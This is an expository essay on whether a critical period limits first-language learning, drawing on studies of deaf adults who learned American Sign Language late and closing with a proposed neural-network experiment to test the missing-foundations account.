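In hearing immigrants, the brain matures while the first language develops. These two processes can be separated in some deaf children, who have learned very little spoken language by the time they encounter a sign language. Fewer than a tenth of deaf children have deaf parents, and the rest may not encounter a sign language until they start school or later. Mayberry (2010), in *Early Language Acquisition and Adult Language Ability*, explains that deaf children who learn language late provide a better test than the well-known cases of abused or abandoned children, because they generally grew up healthy and with families who cared for them, while the abused or abandoned children suffered in many ways besides missing out on language.

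In a 1993 study, Rachel Mayberry compared two groups of deaf adults who had begun learning American Sign Language (ASL) late in childhood. One group had been born deaf and reported knowing little language before ASL. The other had grown up hearing and speaking English until illness made them deaf, mostly between the ages of 8 and 12. Mayberry matched the groups for age, sex and years of signing (at least 20) and asked them to repeat complex ASL sentences. The group that already knew English performed almost like native signers and much better than the group that had learned ASL as a first language.

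A later study with Elizabeth Lock tested English instead. Hearing immigrants who spoke Urdu, Spanish, German or French before learning English at school judged English grammar almost as well as native speakers. So did deaf people who had signed ASL from birth and learned English at the same ages. Deaf people who had little language of any kind before school did poorly. Deafness itself can't explain the difference, because the early signers were also deaf. Mayberry and Kluender (2017), in *Rethinking the critical period for language*, add that the deaf people with little early language were near-native on simple sentences with a subject, verb and object, but fell to chance as the grammar became more complex.

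Mayberry and Kluender describe three teenagers who had almost no language until they first met ASL at 13 or 14. They learned words faster than infants do and soon combined them in pairs, but late starters like these then stay at simple sentences for years. Some had communicated with their families through gestures of their own, which evidently did not substitute for a first language. Late learners can still live full lives. *Effects of Age-of-Acquisition on Proficiency in Polish Sign Language*, which also found an advantage for earlier exposure, describes all its participants as active members of their communities who use the language every day.

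These results count against a simple entrenchment account, which predicts the reverse. A child who becomes deaf at 10 has ten years of English that could interfere with ASL, while a child born deaf has little or none. If an established L1 were the main obstacle, the child born deaf should learn ASL better.

The same comparison is also evidence against maturation as the only cause. Both groups began ASL at similar ages, so they should have done equally well if only the brain's state at that age mattered. Pallier gives this reason in *Age Effects in Language Acquisition and Attrition* for rejecting a purely maturational explanation of late first-language learning.

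An experientialist can reply that late first-language learners lack the foundations that second-language learners have. Anyone who has learned one language already knows how words combine and has had years of practice at remembering sentences, and much of that carries over. The networks often benefited from an earlier language too. An experientialist can consistently say that an L1 both helps and interferes, as long as the help outweighs the interference when the alternative is no language at all. Mayberry and Kluender don't deny that an L1 can interfere. They argue that L2 learning is the wrong place to look for a critical period because the first language has already provided most of what the learner needs.

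But infants lack these foundations too, and they build them within a few years, so the reply is incomplete without an explanation of why an adult with decades of signing doesn't. One possibility is that other functions have taken over the brain tissue language would have needed. Pallier cites a brain-imaging study of deaf people who received cochlear implants, devices that send sound signals to the hearing nerve. Those whose temporal lobes (which include the hearing areas) had been least active beforehand benefited most, presumably because nothing else was using the tissue. If so, early experience does cause the harm, but it is experience of everything except language. This resembles the network model in which an open pathway takes over what a closed one would have learned.

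Mayberry and Kluender prefer an explanation that combines the two accounts. They propose that language experience has to coincide with the brain's growth after birth because each shapes the other. Their evidence includes the case of a man who learned no sign language until he was 21. After 30 years of ASL he recognised signs quickly and accurately, but brain recordings showed almost no activity in the usual language areas of the temporal lobes. They also report that a bundle of fibres linking language areas was less developed in people who had learned a first language very late, but looked the same in native deaf signers and hearing L2 signers. In a reply to commentators on *Rethinking the critical period for language*, they make the stronger claim that early acquisition creates the capacity to learn language. This evidence fits their explanation, but it comes from very few people, and a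 poorly developed connection could result from limited language as well as cause it.

Researchers can also rarely be certain that someone had no first language. *The impact of early language exposure on the neural system supporting language* describes many deaf children as having partly learned a spoken first language from lip-reading and faint sound. The British study *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers* found that grammar judgments worsened with later exposure to sign language up to about age 8, but found no such trend after that age. The late learners seemed to know English well enough to build on it. If the researchers had treated them all as first-language learners, they might have mistaken the levelling-off for the end of a critical period.

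Network studies have hardly examined late first-language learning. Koga and colleagues leave it out because it is difficult to study with computational models. The main difficulty is deciding what a network should learn before language. Training first on programming code or stack exercises helped language models, but neither is much like a childhood of seeing, moving and playing. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest using networks that learn from more than text.

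Such networks could train on video for different lengths of time, with one group also learning a language from the start and another learning none. Both groups would then get the same practice in a new language. If the networks without an early language never caught up, with no change to their learning rate or size, the result would show that missing foundations can cause a lasting deficit. If they did catch up, defenders of the missing-foundations reply would need to explain why people don't.
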